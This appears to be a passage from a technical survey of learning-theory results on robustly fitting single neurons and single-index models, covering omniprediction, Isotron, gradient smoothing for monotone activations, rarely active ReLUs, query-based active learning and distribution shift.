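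For a ReLU with fixed tail parameters, μ is proportional to λ²γ and the approximation factor is proportional to 1/(λ⁴γ²), so halving λ multiplies the factor by 16. In the example with inputs +1 and −1, λ is only 0.01, so the theorem's guarantee is very weak. Even for Gaussian inputs, γ = 0.5 gives λ ≈ 0.31. Then 1/(λ⁴γ²) is about 440 before any other constants, far above the 5.8 that the direct calculation gives.

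The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on the matching loss, with a fresh batch of examples for each step. If the tails fall exponentially, it needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors in d and 1/ε. If they fall as 1/r^k for some k > 4, it needs about d·(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)). For ε = 0.01, this is 10,000d for k = 5, 100d for k = 6 and 10d for k = 8. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needed d/ε² examples even for log-concave inputs. Wang and colleagues also cover the leaky ReLU and adapt the method to GELU, but they do not cover the sigmoid, because its slope has no positive lower bound for positive z.

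### One predictor for every activation

A learner that does not know σ does not know which matching loss to minimize. An omnipredictor solves this problem with a single function p(x) that works for many losses at once. A user chooses an activation σ and converts p(x) into the score σ⁻¹(p(x)). For every σ in a large family, the matching loss of this score must be at most ε above that of the best linear score w·x.

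In work published in 2023, Gopalan, Hu, Kim, Reingold and Wieder showed that two conditions are enough:

- **Multiaccuracy:** E[(y − p(x))·xᵢ] is zero for every coordinate i.
- **Calibration:** among inputs with the same prediction q, the average label is q.

Neither condition involves σ. Together they suffice because they allow p(x) to replace y without changing the matching loss, which for a score t(x) is E[S(t(x)) − y·t(x)], where S is the antiderivative of σ. Multiaccuracy allows this replacement for linear scores, and calibration allows it for the score σ⁻¹(p(x)), because that score depends on x only through p(x). After the replacement, t = σ⁻¹(p(x)) minimizes S(t) − p(x)·t at each input, so no linear score can have a smaller loss.

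Gollakota and colleagues combine this result with their comparison of the two losses to show that the omnipredictor has a square loss of at most about (β/α)·OPT if the unknown activation has slopes between α and β. For an activation with flat parts, such as the ReLU, they compare it with the tilted activation σ(z) + sz for a small s > 0. The tilt changes the best neuron's outputs by at most s²κW² in mean square, and the ratio of slopes becomes about 1/s. Setting s = √OPT/(W√κ) balances the two effects. The algorithm does not need s as an input, because the omnipredictor's guarantee holds for every tilted activation at once.

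The resulting square loss is O(W√(κ·OPT)) + ε, and the running time and number of examples are polynomial in d, W, κ and 1/ε. This bound holds for labels between 0 and 1, every non-decreasing activation with slope at most 1, and all inputs with bounded second moment. The calculation above gave the same rate for a known activation. The learner is improper. Later algorithms achieve constant-factor approximations for unknown activations under stronger assumptions on the inputs.

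Some dependence on W is necessary. Gollakota and colleagues adapt the 2022 hardness construction to show that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently distinguish random labels from labels that a sigmoid neuron, with weights of length polynomial in d, fits with a loss that tends to zero as d grows. This rules out any guarantee of the form OPT^c with a fixed c > 0 and no dependence on W, even if OPT^c is multiplied by exp(O(log^(1/5) W)), which grows more slowly than any power of W. The bound W√OPT is consistent with this because it exceeds 1 on the hard data. Gollakota and colleagues leave open whether a smaller factor could replace W.

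### Isotron with arbitrary labels

The 2023 omnipredictor repeatedly sorts its errors into buckets and corrects them, and it needs at least about 1/ε¹⁰ examples. Hu, Tian and Yang (2024) showed in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* that Isotron does the same job with far fewer examples. They assume bounded inputs and weights and nothing about the labels. The guarantee has no constant factor, but it is for matching losses, so it does not contradict the hardness of reaching OPT + ε in the square loss.

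The argument is short if the inputs have length at most 1, the labels lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm can use exact averages. Let p_t be the prediction in round t, and let g_t = E[(y − p_t(x))·x] be the step that Isotron adds to the weights. Isotonic regression calibrates p_t. It also ensures that g_t·w_t is at most zero, since otherwise a steeper function would fit the labels better. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and after T rounds the weights have length at most √T. These weights are the sum of all the steps, so for every v of length at most 1,

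(1/T)·Σ_t E[(y − p_t(x))·(v·x)] ≤ 1/√T.

This inequality is a one-sided form of multiaccuracy, averaged over the rounds, and it is enough for the comparison with linear scores. About 1/ε² rounds reduce the error to ε. The predictor keeps all the rounds because no single round is guaranteed to satisfy the inequality for every v. For a given σ, averaging the scores σ⁻¹(p_t(x)) works because the matching loss is convex. The output combines about 1/ε² neurons, each with its own fitted activation.

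In Hu and colleagues' analysis, Isotron needs about 1/ε⁴ examples, or 1/ε² if the activations' slopes also have a positive minimum. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples, or 100 with the minimum slope, compared with 10 billion for the earlier method.

*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) reaches the rate 1/ε² for labels of 0 or 1 without requiring the minimum slope. This rate is the best possible even for a single loss. The paper builds on a 2025 algorithm but avoids a step in the original version that finds the best halfspace for arbitrary data, which is an NP-hard problem. However, the resulting predictor is not a combination of neurons, so it lacks the simple structure of Isotron's output.

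Hu and colleagues asked in 2024 whether one neuron with a fitted activation could replace the 1/ε² neurons. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues proved that it can in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (November 2026). For bounded inputs and labels between 0 and 1, some function ρ(w·x) with non-decreasing ρ exactly matches the best linear score simultaneously for all non-decreasing activations up to a given slope. The labels need not follow any single-index model.

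The theorem shows that such a neuron exists when the data distribution is known. Bateni and colleagues also give a learner that finds a nearly optimal neuron from about 1/ε² examples, regardless of the dimension. The guarantee covers a family of smooth losses that excludes the ordinary logistic loss. The learner searches a finite list of candidates, and they do not claim it runs in polynomial time in general. The known efficient omnipredictors still output something more complicated than a single neuron.

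## Can every monotone activation be handled, known or unknown?

For Gaussian inputs, the answer is yes. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches C·OPT + ε for every known non-decreasing activation with bounded slope, with the same constant C for all of them. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues extended this guarantee to activations that the learner does not know.

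Earlier constant-factor methods required stronger assumptions about the activation. The 2023 sharpness method, for instance, requires the slope to stay above some a > 0 for all positive z, and its factor grows without limit as a approaches 0. A ReLU with a strongly negative bias violates this condition. With bias −4, the neuron computes max(0, v·x − 4), so its activation is flat up to z = 4, a value that v·x rarely exceeds on Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent on the square loss has a constant-factor guarantee for moderate biases, but the constant worsens quickly as the bias becomes more negative.

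### How a rarely active neuron misleads the gradient

Anxin Guo and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan describe the difficulty in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024). In their example, with numbers filled in, the inputs are standard Gaussian and v has length 1. Where v·x is positive, the label equals the neuron's output, max(0, v·x − 4). Where v·x is negative, the neuron outputs 0 but the label is 0.00025.

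The neuron with weights v has a loss of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ on these labels, a hundredth of the loss of always outputting 0. A learner with a constant-factor guarantee for C below 100 therefore has to find something better than the zero function.

Suppose the bias and the length of v are given, and the learner only has to find the direction of v. It keeps w at length 1 and uses only the part of each gradient that is perpendicular to w. With the matching loss, a step turns w towards v only if E[y·(v·x)] is positive. The correct labels contribute 0.000032 to this average and the small false labels contribute −0.0001. The sum is negative, so every step turns w away from v. The method ends at −v, where the loss is about 200 times the loss at v.

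The square loss does no better from a typical start. Its slope factor keeps only the inputs with w·x ≥ 4. In high dimensions, a random w is nearly perpendicular to v, and if it is exactly perpendicular, this selection is independent of v·x. Both contributions then shrink by the same factor, so the contribution from the false labels is still three times as large.

As in the earlier example for the matching loss, many tiny label errors outweigh a few large labels in the gradient. A negative bias worsens this by making the useful labels so rare.

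### Looking only at large labels

Guo and Vijayaraghavan get around this by ignoring small labels at first. They select the examples with |y| ≥ 1/|b|, where b is the bias, and compute the matrix

E[x xᵀ · 1(|y| ≥ 1/|b|)].

Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the selected inputs have the largest mean square. In the example, the threshold of 0.25 removes all the false labels and leaves only inputs with v·x ≥ 4.25. On these, (v·x)² averages about 20 and the square of any perpendicular coordinate averages 1, so the top eigenvector is v or −v.

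An adversary could create false labels above the threshold, but each one adds at least 1/b² to the squared error, so OPT limits how many there can be. If the zero function's loss is more than α times OPT, the number of these false labels is at most a constant multiple of 1/α times the number of inputs on which the neuron is active. The adversary can place them on inputs that are extreme in some other direction, but this adds only a factor of order log α. So for large α and a sufficiently negative bias, the eigenvector is close to v, up to sign. If the zero function's loss is at most α times OPT, the learner can output the zero function.

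This gives a rough direction, which a modified gradient descent then refines. Each example receives the weight

exp(½|b|·(w·x) − b²/8),

which has the same effect as moving the centre of the Gaussian by |b|/2 in the direction of w. With b = −4 and w close to v, the inputs are now centred about 2 units from the point where the neuron becomes active instead of 4, so the neuron is active much more often. The update also ignores inputs on which w·x is below about |b|. In the proof, the correct labels dominate the update if w·v is at least 0.9, and the error in direction then shrinks by a constant factor per step.

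The full algorithm tries a grid of values for the bias and the length of v. It uses ordinary linear regression for large positive biases and the earlier gradient descent for moderate ones, then keeps the neuron with the lowest loss. It is a proper learner and runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and W, the largest allowed length of the weights.

The special weights may be avoidable. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent on the square loss, with w kept at length 1, also reaches a constant factor if the starting angle is at most of order 1/|b|. The difficulty for gradient descent is therefore finding a good enough start.

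### What no gradient method can do alone

Guo and Vijayaraghavan also prove that some step like the label threshold is necessary. Their lower bound covers correlational algorithms, which use the labels only through averages E[y·g(x)]. Gradient descent on either loss is one example. For any constant C, reaching error C·OPT + ε for ReLUs of arbitrary bias requires such an algorithm to use either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or answers accurate to d^(−F(ε)), where F(ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks.

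The proof expands the neuron in Hermite polynomials. Without a bias, the parts of degree 0 and 1 make up 82% of a ReLU's mean squared output. With bias −4, the parts up to degree 3 together make up less than 2%. Suppose the labels are the output of this neuron with those parts removed. The neuron's loss is then less than 2% of its mean squared output, so the best neuron's loss is about fifty times smaller than the zero function's. But the labels have zero correlation with every polynomial of degree 3 or less, so a correlational algorithm has to search among roughly d⁴ products of coordinates. With a more negative bias, more degrees can be removed for the same relative loss.

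Unlike the earlier hardness results for Gaussian inputs, this one rules out constant-factor approximation, but only for correlational algorithms. It does not apply to the label threshold, because 1(|y| ≥ 1/|b|) is not proportional to y. The algorithm is still a statistical query algorithm, since it needs only averages over the data. Researchers already knew of problems that separate correlational algorithms from statistical query algorithms, but those had realizable labels. Guo and Vijayaraghavan describe theirs as the first agnostic example and arguably the simplest.

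They also regard the misleading gradients as strong evidence that every variant of gradient descent would fail here, including those outside the correlational class. The 2026 result shows that this conclusion is too broad if the variant may choose its starting point by other means.

### Matching the smoothing to the angle

Zarifis and colleagues treat all monotone activations at once by asking which inputs a gradient step should count. As before, w and v have length 1, and θ is the angle between them. Write x⊥ for the part of x perpendicular to w. Both kinds of gradient descent turn w in a direction of the form

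E[y · h(w·x) · x⊥],

apart from a constant factor. The square loss has h = σ′, and the matching loss has h = 1.

The inner product of this direction with v measures how strongly the step turns w towards v. With Gaussian inputs, it is at least

sin²θ · E[σ′(v·x)·h(w·x)] − sin θ · √OPT · ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖² is the average of h(z)² over a standard normal z. The first term comes from the correct labels σ(v·x), and the second is the most that label errors can subtract. A good h makes the first term large compared with ‖h‖.

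The best choice follows from a property of the Gaussian. If the learner knows that w·x = z, then v·x is still uncertain, and is distributed as z·cos θ + ξ·sin θ for an independent standard normal ξ. The best h(z) is proportional to the average slope of σ over this range of possible values. In the paper's notation it is T_ρσ′ with ρ = cos θ, where

T_ρf(z) = E[f(ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ)].

The operator T_ρ smooths a function by averaging it over Gaussian noise. A smaller ρ means more smoothing, and ρ = 1 means none.

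The effect is easy to calculate for a steep activation that is 0 below z = 1, rises linearly to 1 at z = 1.001 and stays at 1 above that. The last three columns give the largest OPT at which the bound guarantees a step towards v.

| Angle θ | Mean squared gap between the two neurons | Square loss | Matching loss | Smoothing with ρ = cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5° | 0.039 | 0.00004 | 0.0023 | 0.014 |
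| 1.15° | 0.0039 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 |

The square loss counts only inputs where w·x is between 1 and 1.001. For most of those inputs, v·x lies outside that interval, where σ is flat. The matching loss counts all inputs equally, including the many where both neurons are certain to be flat and only label errors contribute. Smoothing counts the inputs where v·x is plausibly near 1.

At both angles, the gap between the neurons is about 2.8 times the OPT that smoothing tolerates. So w keeps approaching v until the gap is a constant multiple of OPT, as a constant-factor guarantee requires. For the matching loss, the same ratio rises from 17 to 165 as the angle shrinks. For the square loss, it is about 1,000 at the larger angle and would be higher with a steeper activation.

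The learner can smooth the activation by adding noise to the inputs. It replaces each x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ, where ξ is a fresh Gaussian vector, and leaves the label unchanged. When the gradient of the square loss is averaged over many noisy copies, the smoothed slope T_ρσ′ replaces σ′. The noise provably helps in this setting, although practitioners often add noise to training data in this way with mixed results.

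### The alignment inequality and where it fails

Let −g be the smoothed update direction E[y·T_ρσ′(w·x)·x⊥]. Zarifis and colleagues prove that

−g·v ≥ (2/3) · ‖T_√(ρ cos θ) σ′‖² · sin²θ

under two conditions:

- ρ ≤ cos θ, so the learner smooths at least as much as the angle calls for, and
- sin θ ≥ 3√OPT / ‖T_ρσ′‖, so the correct labels outweigh the errors.

The right-hand side is positive, so a suitably short step reduces the angle.

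The second condition eventually fails as w approaches v. If ρ is close to cos θ at that point, the failure is harmless, because w already has a loss of order OPT. If ρ is much smaller than cos θ, the condition may have failed only because too much smoothing blurred the signal. The algorithm therefore has to reduce the smoothing as the angle shrinks, without ever observing the angle.

The learner follows a fixed schedule. It first assumes that the angle between w and v equals an upper bound, sets ρ to the cosine of that angle, and multiplies 1 − ρ by (255/256)² after each step. This lowers the assumed angle by about 0.4% per step, so halving it takes about 177 steps. Each step's length is about an eighth of the assumed angle. While the inequality holds, the true angle shrinks at least as fast as the assumed one. If w is already much closer to v than assumed, a step may increase the true angle,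 but the step is too short to push it past the assumed value. After a number of steps logarithmic in 1/ε, at least one of the weight vectors must be good, and the learner finds it by testing them.

In 2023, Damian, Nichani, Ge and Lee published an earlier method that used a fixed amount of smoothing. It works for realizable labels, but Zarifis and colleagues note that it fails in the agnostic setting, even for monotone activations.

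The second condition can also fail at large angles. For an activation that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 4, the condition allows an OPT of up to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at 15 degrees, but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 90 degrees, about 420 times less. A random start is therefore not good enough.

Monotonicity provides a better one. For any threshold t, the inputs with σ(v·x) ≥ t lie on one side of a plane perpendicular to v. Replacing each label y with 1 if y ≥ t and 0 otherwise therefore gives a halfspace problem with some wrong labels. Zarifis and colleagues show that for some t, the share of wrong labels is small compared with the share of inputs beyond the plane. An existing halfspace algorithm then finds w within an angle of order 1/M of v, where M is the distance from zero beyond which one can treat σ as flat. For bounded activations, M grows only like the square root of log(1/ε).

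The initialization also lets the method avoid the lower bound of Guo and Vijayaraghavan, because it thresholds the labels, which is not a correlational operation, even though every smoothed gradient step afterward is correlational.

The proof uses monotonicity again at the end. Once w is close to v, the loss of w is at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times the size of σ's Hermite components of degree above roughly 1/θ². These components represent fast oscillation, which smoothing removes and the gradient does not capture. For a general activation, they could make up almost the whole function. A monotone function cannot oscillate, and the proof approximates σ by staircases to show that these components are small enough if the angle θ is below a constant times 1/M.

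### Which monotone activations qualify

For activations with slope at most b and weights of length at most W, the method needs about

d(bW)²/ε + d/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. Steeper activations and longer weights require more data, but C stays the same. This matters because a long weight vector is equivalent to a steeper activation, so earlier factors that depended on the slope grew with W too.

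Zarifis and colleagues allow activations with unbounded slope. They require only that the average of |σ(z)|^(2+ζ) over a standard normal z is at most some number B, for some ζ > 0. This includes staircases and halfspaces with any threshold. The number of examples needed is then about d(B/ε)^(2/ζ)/ε + d/ε². For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 1,000d when ζ = 1 and 100,000d when ζ = ½.

A bounded average of σ(z)² would not be enough. Consider an activation that equals 1/√p on the highest values of z, which have total probability p, and 0 elsewhere. The average of σ(z)² is 1 for every p. If p is one in a million, the neuron outputs 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. Even if all the labels are correct, the learner needs on the order of d/p examples to find the direction, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every p. The condition with ζ > 0 excludes this family because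 the average of |σ(z)|^(2+ζ) equals p^(−ζ/2), which grows without limit as p shrinks.

### When the learner must also find the activation

If σ is unknown, the learner must compete with the best activation as well as the best weights, and the slopes of σ that appear in the gradient are also unknown.

A natural approach is to alternate between fitting an activation to the current weights, as Isotron does, and using that activation to improve the weights. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to obtain the first efficient constant-factor guarantee for unknown activations. The guarantee requires σ(0) = 0, a slope of at most b everywhere and a slope of at least a > 0 for positive inputs. The approximation factor is a polynomial in b/a, so the guarantee becomes useless as a approaches 0.

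Even for this narrower class, the gradient of the matching loss can be misleading. In a version of their example, the labels are exactly v·x, the current weights are w = ½v, and the current guess for the activation is u(z) = 4z. The neuron outputs 2v·x, which is twice the label, so the gradient step shortens w and moves it further from v. But w already points in the right direction, and the error comes from the guessed slope. The data also do not determine the length of w, since the activation 2z with weights ½v gives the same outputs as the activation z with weights v.

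Zarifis and colleagues therefore keep the length of w fixed during each run and refit the activation before every step. They prove that the matching-loss gradient, computed with the fitted activation, points in a useful direction until the loss is of order OPT. They run the method once for each length in a grid and keep the best result.

This alternation does not obviously extend to all monotone activations. The smoothed gradient uses the slope of σ, and two activations can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. Wang and colleagues could not see how to guarantee that the fitted activation has the right smoothed slope when an adversary controls the label errors. They avoid the problem by choosing the update direction without estimating σ.

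Their method cuts the input space into thin slabs perpendicular to w, so that w·x is nearly constant within each slab. For each slab i, it computes the vector

gᵢ = average of y·x⊥ over the inputs in the slab.

Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to w that points from w towards v. If the labels were correct, every gᵢ would be a non-negative multiple of u, and the multiple would be sin θ times the smoothed slope of σ on that slab. The vectors therefore contain the information that the smoothed gradient would have used. The method combines them into the matrix

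M = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability of slab i, and takes its top eigenvector.

In the direction u, this matrix has size of order sin²θ·‖T_cos θ σ′‖². Label errors contribute at most order OPT in any perpendicular direction. The top eigenvector therefore lies within 45 degrees of u or −u if sin θ is at least 40√OPT/‖T_cos θ σ′‖. This condition on sin θ is the same as in the known-activation case with ρ = cos θ, except that the constant is larger.

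An eigenvector is defined only up to sign, so it does not determine whether the learner should move along it or against it. Averaging all the gᵢ is not a reliable way to choose the sign, because that average is the update of the matching loss, and label errors can reverse it. The algorithm instead picks the sign at random at each step. The number of steps is proportional to log(L/ε), where L is the largest slope of the activation, so the probability that all the choices are correct is polynomial in ε and 1/L, and enough repetitions produce a successful run.

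The theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the procedure is far from practical as written. The algorithm multiplies its assumed angle by 127/128 at each step, so halving the angle takes about 88 steps. If every sign must be right, each halving multiplies the expected number of runs by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

The learner again gets its starting point by thresholding the labels. Because σ is unknown, it cannot compute the right threshold, so it tries a grid of them and keeps all the resulting weight vectors. A final test selects a weight vector together with a fitted monotone activation. Fitting the activation for a fixed w is much easier than finding w because it is a one-dimensional problem.

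For activations with slope at most L and weights of length at most W, the method reaches C·OPT + ε from

d² · poly(1/ε, W, L)

examples, where C is again a universal constant. The extra factor of d compared with the known-activation result comes with the move from estimating a gradient to estimating a matrix. The slope bound is again optional, and the same condition on the average of |σ(z)|^(2+ζ) can replace it. For Gaussian inputs, this improves on the omnipredictor's bound of order W√OPT, and the output is a single neuron.

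### Activations that rise and fall

Some activations that are not monotone are hard to learn. Zarifis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Song, Zadik and Bruna that learning periodic neurons is cryptographically hard, even with Gaussian inputs and only a small amount of random noise.

Positive results depend on the activation's information exponent k, the lowest positive degree at which its Hermite expansion has a nonzero term. The ReLU has k = 1, z² and |z| have k = 2, and z³ − 3z has k = 3. A higher exponent makes it harder to get an initial estimate of the direction of v.

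*Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) gives an agnostic learner for known activations with constant k. It assumes weights of length 1, an activation scaled so that ‖σ‖ = 1, a bounded fourth moment and a first nonzero coefficient that is not too small. The learner then uses on the order of d^⌈k/2⌉ + d/ε examples, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. In 1,000 dimensions, the first term is 1,000 for |z| and a million for z³ − 3z.

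The loss is at most of order ‖σ′‖·OPT + ε. This is a constant-factor guarantee for any fixed activation, but the factor grows with the activation's steepness. For the steep activation in the table above, scaled to ‖σ‖ = 1, ‖σ′‖ is about 39. If the weight vector can have length up to W instead of 1, the factor also grows with W.

The 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues contains a theorem without any condition on k, but it assumes a good start. Let θ₀ be the starting angle, and let

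A = ‖σ′‖² / ‖T_√(cos θ₀) σ′‖²,

which measures how much of the slope survives smoothing at that angle. Gradient descent on the square loss, with w kept at length 1, then reaches a loss of order A²·OPT, apart from the extra error ε. For a Hermite polynomial of degree m, A is 1/(cos θ₀)^(m−1). A start at 30 degrees gives A² ≈ 1.8 for degree 3 and A² ≈ 315 for degree 21. The more an activation oscillates, the closer the start must be. The theorem does not provide the start, and the threshold trick requires a monotone activation.

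### Beyond Gaussian inputs

The smoothing argument relies heavily on the inputs being Gaussian. It requires the components of x along w and perpendicular to w to be independent, so that the uncertainty about v·x has the same form for every value of w·x. The search for a starting point also uses a halfspace algorithm designed for Gaussian inputs.

Wang and colleagues reported in August 2025 that constant-factor learning beyond Gaussian inputs was an open problem even for two kinds of known activation, ReLUs with arbitrary bias and halfspaces with arbitrary threshold. They identified halfspaces as the main obstacle. The June 2026 work by Diakonikolas and colleagues on ReLUs with arbitrary bias still assumes Gaussian inputs, although it also lets the learner request labels.

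For log-concave and similarly spread inputs, the 2024 method of Zarifis and colleagues achieves a constant-factor approximation when the activation is unknown, provided its slope stays above a positive constant for all positive z. This condition excludes ReLUs with a negative bias, which are flat just above zero, as well as halfspaces and sigmoids.

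## What changes when labels can be requested or the inputs shift?

A learner that can request the label of any input needs far fewer labels when the best neuron is rarely active. For Gaussian inputs, such requests also reduce the computing time needed to reach OPT + ε, though not to polynomial time. If the data may shift between training and use, constant-factor guarantees still exist, but the benchmark is the best neuron's loss on unfavourable data.

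### Finding the rare active inputs

Let p be the share of inputs on which the best ReLU is non-zero. For a ReLU with bias −4, a weight vector v of length 1 and standard Gaussian inputs, p is about 1/31,600. The learner needs about d inputs on which the ReLU is non-zero to determine v, so it needs about d/p random examples, even if every label is correct.

In the query model, the learner can pick any point in space and receive its label. After about 1/p attempts, it finds one active input. Most points close to that input are also active, so about d more queries are enough.

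Pool-based active learning is more restrictive. The learner draws m unlabelled inputs at random and chooses which to have labelled. Choosing helps little, because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so one active input reveals little about which others are active. In their 2026 paper on ReLU regression with queries, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that such a learner still needs about d/(p log m) labels, even if all labels are correct.

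The table gives the numbers for d = 1,000 and bias −4, leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors.

| Access to labels | Labels needed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | d/p | 32 million |
| Pool of 10¹² unlabelled inputs | at least d/(p log m) | 1.1 million |
| Queries at any point | 1/p + d | 33,000 |

For arbitrary labels and Gaussian inputs, the query algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches C·OPT + ε in polynomial time, where C is a true constant. Up to logarithmic factors, it uses

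d + min(1/p, R²/ε)

queries, where R is the largest allowed length of the weights. The second term never exceeds R²/ε because a neuron that is active even more rarely has a mean squared output of order ε or less, and the zero function is then good enough.

If all labels were correct, the learner could find an active input without a search by querying a point very far from the origin and the point opposite. One of the two would almost certainly have a large value of v·x and a non-zero label. But an adversary can set all labels far from the origin to 0 while barely increasing OPT, since Gaussian inputs almost never fall there. The learner then has to search among typical inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this idea to prove that roughly 1/p + d queries are necessary, even with unlimited computing time and an OPT far smaller than p.

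### How the query algorithm works

Like the earlier methods for random examples, the algorithm thresholds the labels to get a starting direction. A 2024 query algorithm for halfspaces then brings w within an angle of order 1/|b| of v, where b is the bias when the weights have length 1.

Each later step draws Gaussian inputs on which the current neuron is active and queries their labels. A direct calculation shows that, at bias −4 and an angle of 14 degrees from the current neuron, the best neuron is active on about 60% of these inputs, compared with 0.003% of random ones. About d queries, up to logarithmic factors, are therefore enough for a useful gradient step.

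The learner also has to find the bias and the length of v. Earlier methods try a fine grid of values, but repeating the procedure for every grid point would cancel the reduction in labels. The new algorithm uses a much coarser grid, then improves the length and bias by gradient descent between updates of the direction. It has to shrink the errors in all three together, because errors in the direction distort the updates of the length and bias, and errors in the length and bias add noise to the updates of the direction.

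Finally, the learner must choose among several candidate neurons. Testing them on random inputs would take about 1/ε² labels, most of them for inputs where the candidates agree. For each pair of candidates, the algorithm instead queries inputs with probability proportional to the squared difference between their outputs. The number of queries then depends only on the number of candidates.

### Choosing labels from a fixed set of inputs

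Earlier work on active learning made no assumption about the inputs. The learner has a fixed table of n inputs and decides which ones to have labelled. Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*, sample inputs according to their leverage scores. If X is the table with one input per row, the score of xᵢ is

xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

which is high when xᵢ points in a direction that few other inputs cover.

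Suppose a table of a million inputs contains 100 coordinate vectors, and the rest are zero vectors. Only the coordinate vectors provide information about the weights, and uniform sampling would rarely pick any of them. Each coordinate vector has leverage score 1, and every zero vector has score 0. The scores do not depend on the labels, so the learner can request all its labels at once. This is useful if each label requires a physical experiment or a long simulation.

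For a known activation with σ(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, about d/ε² labels are enough to find weights w with

L(w) ≤ C·OPT + ε·(average of (v·x)²),

where L and OPT are averages over the table and C is a true constant. A 2023 predecessor needed about d²/ε⁴ labels. It also showed that the last term is unavoidable, since without it the number of labels can grow like 2^d.

That term makes the bound weak for rarely active neurons. With bias −4 and Gaussian inputs, the neuron's mean squared output is about 0.000003, while the average of (v·x)² is 1. The bound improves on the zero function only if ε is below 0.000003, so d/ε² must be at least about 10¹⁴ when d = 1,000. Leverage scores are more useful when a few unusual inputs matter most.

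*Near-optimal Active Regression of Single-Index Models* (Li and Tai, 2025) lowered C to 1 + ε with about the same number of labels, and proved that this number is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For unknown activations, Gajjar and colleagues had obtained only a constant factor. *Active Regression for Single-Index Models with Unknown Link Functions* (In, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved this to 1 + ε, but introduced extra factors of log n.

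A factor of 1 + ε for arbitrary inputs is consistent with the hardness results because these papers count labels, not computing time. After obtaining the labels, the learner still has to fit a neuron to them, which is a nonconvex problem. Li and Tai assume that a solver for it is available. Gajjar and colleagues report that gradient descent works well in practice but do not analyse its running time.

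### Whether queries remove the hardness

Queries remove part of the computational hardness when the inputs are Gaussian. In the data that makes error OPT + ε hard to reach, the labels follow a pattern along a hidden direction v, and random examples are too far apart to reveal v. A learner with queries can compare the labels of two nearby points. The labels differ only if the points differ along v, so these comparisons help locate v.

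Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*, turn this into an algorithm for arbitrary labels. It uses queries to estimate the gradient of a smoothed version of the labels, finds the few directions in which the labels vary most, and fits a polynomial in those directions alone. The running time for a ReLU with weights of bounded length falls from d^poly(1/ε) to

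poly(d) · 2^poly(1/ε).

If ε shrinks no faster than a small power of 1/log d, this running time is polynomial in d, whereas learning from random examples takes longer than any polynomial. The target error is OPT + ε, with a factor of exactly 1 on OPT. The learner is improper. The method also works for unknown activations with bounded slope.

The exponential dependence on 1/ε remains, and the paper gives evidence that proper learners cannot avoid it even with queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, for arbitrary input distributions, a 2008 result by Feldman extends the known hardness to learners with queries. A distribution may give no probability to the points that would be most useful to query, so an adversary can label them freely without affecting OPT.

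Polynomial-time algorithms could already reach the weaker target C·OPT + ε from random examples when the inputs are Gaussian. The 2026 query algorithm for ReLUs therefore needs fewer labels but does not overcome any computational barrier.

### When the data shift after training

*Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, published in 2024, lets an adversary reweight the examples as well as choose the labels. Let D be the training distribution and Q the shifted one. The learner tries to find weights that minimise

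max over Q of { E_Q[(σ(w·x) − y)²] − ν·χ²(Q, D) }.

Here χ²(Q, D) is the average under D of (r − 1)², where r is the factor by which Q changes an example's probability. The number ν sets how heavily a shift is penalized. Because Q reweights whole examples, it can change how labels relate to inputs, but it cannot introduce examples that never occur under D.

For large enough ν, the worst reweighting has a simple form. If ℓ is the squared error on an example,

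r = 1 + (ℓ − average ℓ)/(2ν).

Suppose 10% of the examples have squared error 1, the rest have squared error 0, and ν = 1. The high-error examples each get weight 1.45 and the others 0.95, so the high-error examples' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 14.5%. Substituting the formula for the weights into the objective gives the mean squared error plus the variance of ℓ divided by 4ν. Errors concentrated on a few examples therefore raise the objective more than the same total error spread evenly.

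The algorithm alternates between increasing the weight of examples with large errors and moving w along the matching-loss gradient of the reweighted data. Let v be the best weight vector for the objective, Q* the worst-case distribution for v, and OPT the square loss of v under Q*. From about d/ε² bounded examples, the algorithm finds a weight vector whose loss under Q* is at most C·OPT + ε. Earlier guarantees for shifted data mostly required a convex loss, and those for nonconvex methods ensured only a point with zero gradient.

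The proof relies on sharpness, so it needs input tails that fall exponentially and inputs that spread in every direction within the region where the best neuron is clearly active. These conditions now apply to Q*, which the learner does not know in advance. The activation must meet the same slope conditions as in the 2023 sharpness method and also be convex, with σ(0) = 0, like the ReLU and leaky ReLU.

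The factor C depends on the constants in these conditions but not on the dimension. For a ReLU and a Gaussian Q*, the paper's formulas give a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵. The theorem also requires ν to be large enough that χ²(Q*, D) is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a typical example's weight changes by at most about 0.0025%. As written, the theorem therefore guarantees a constant factor only for tiny shifts.

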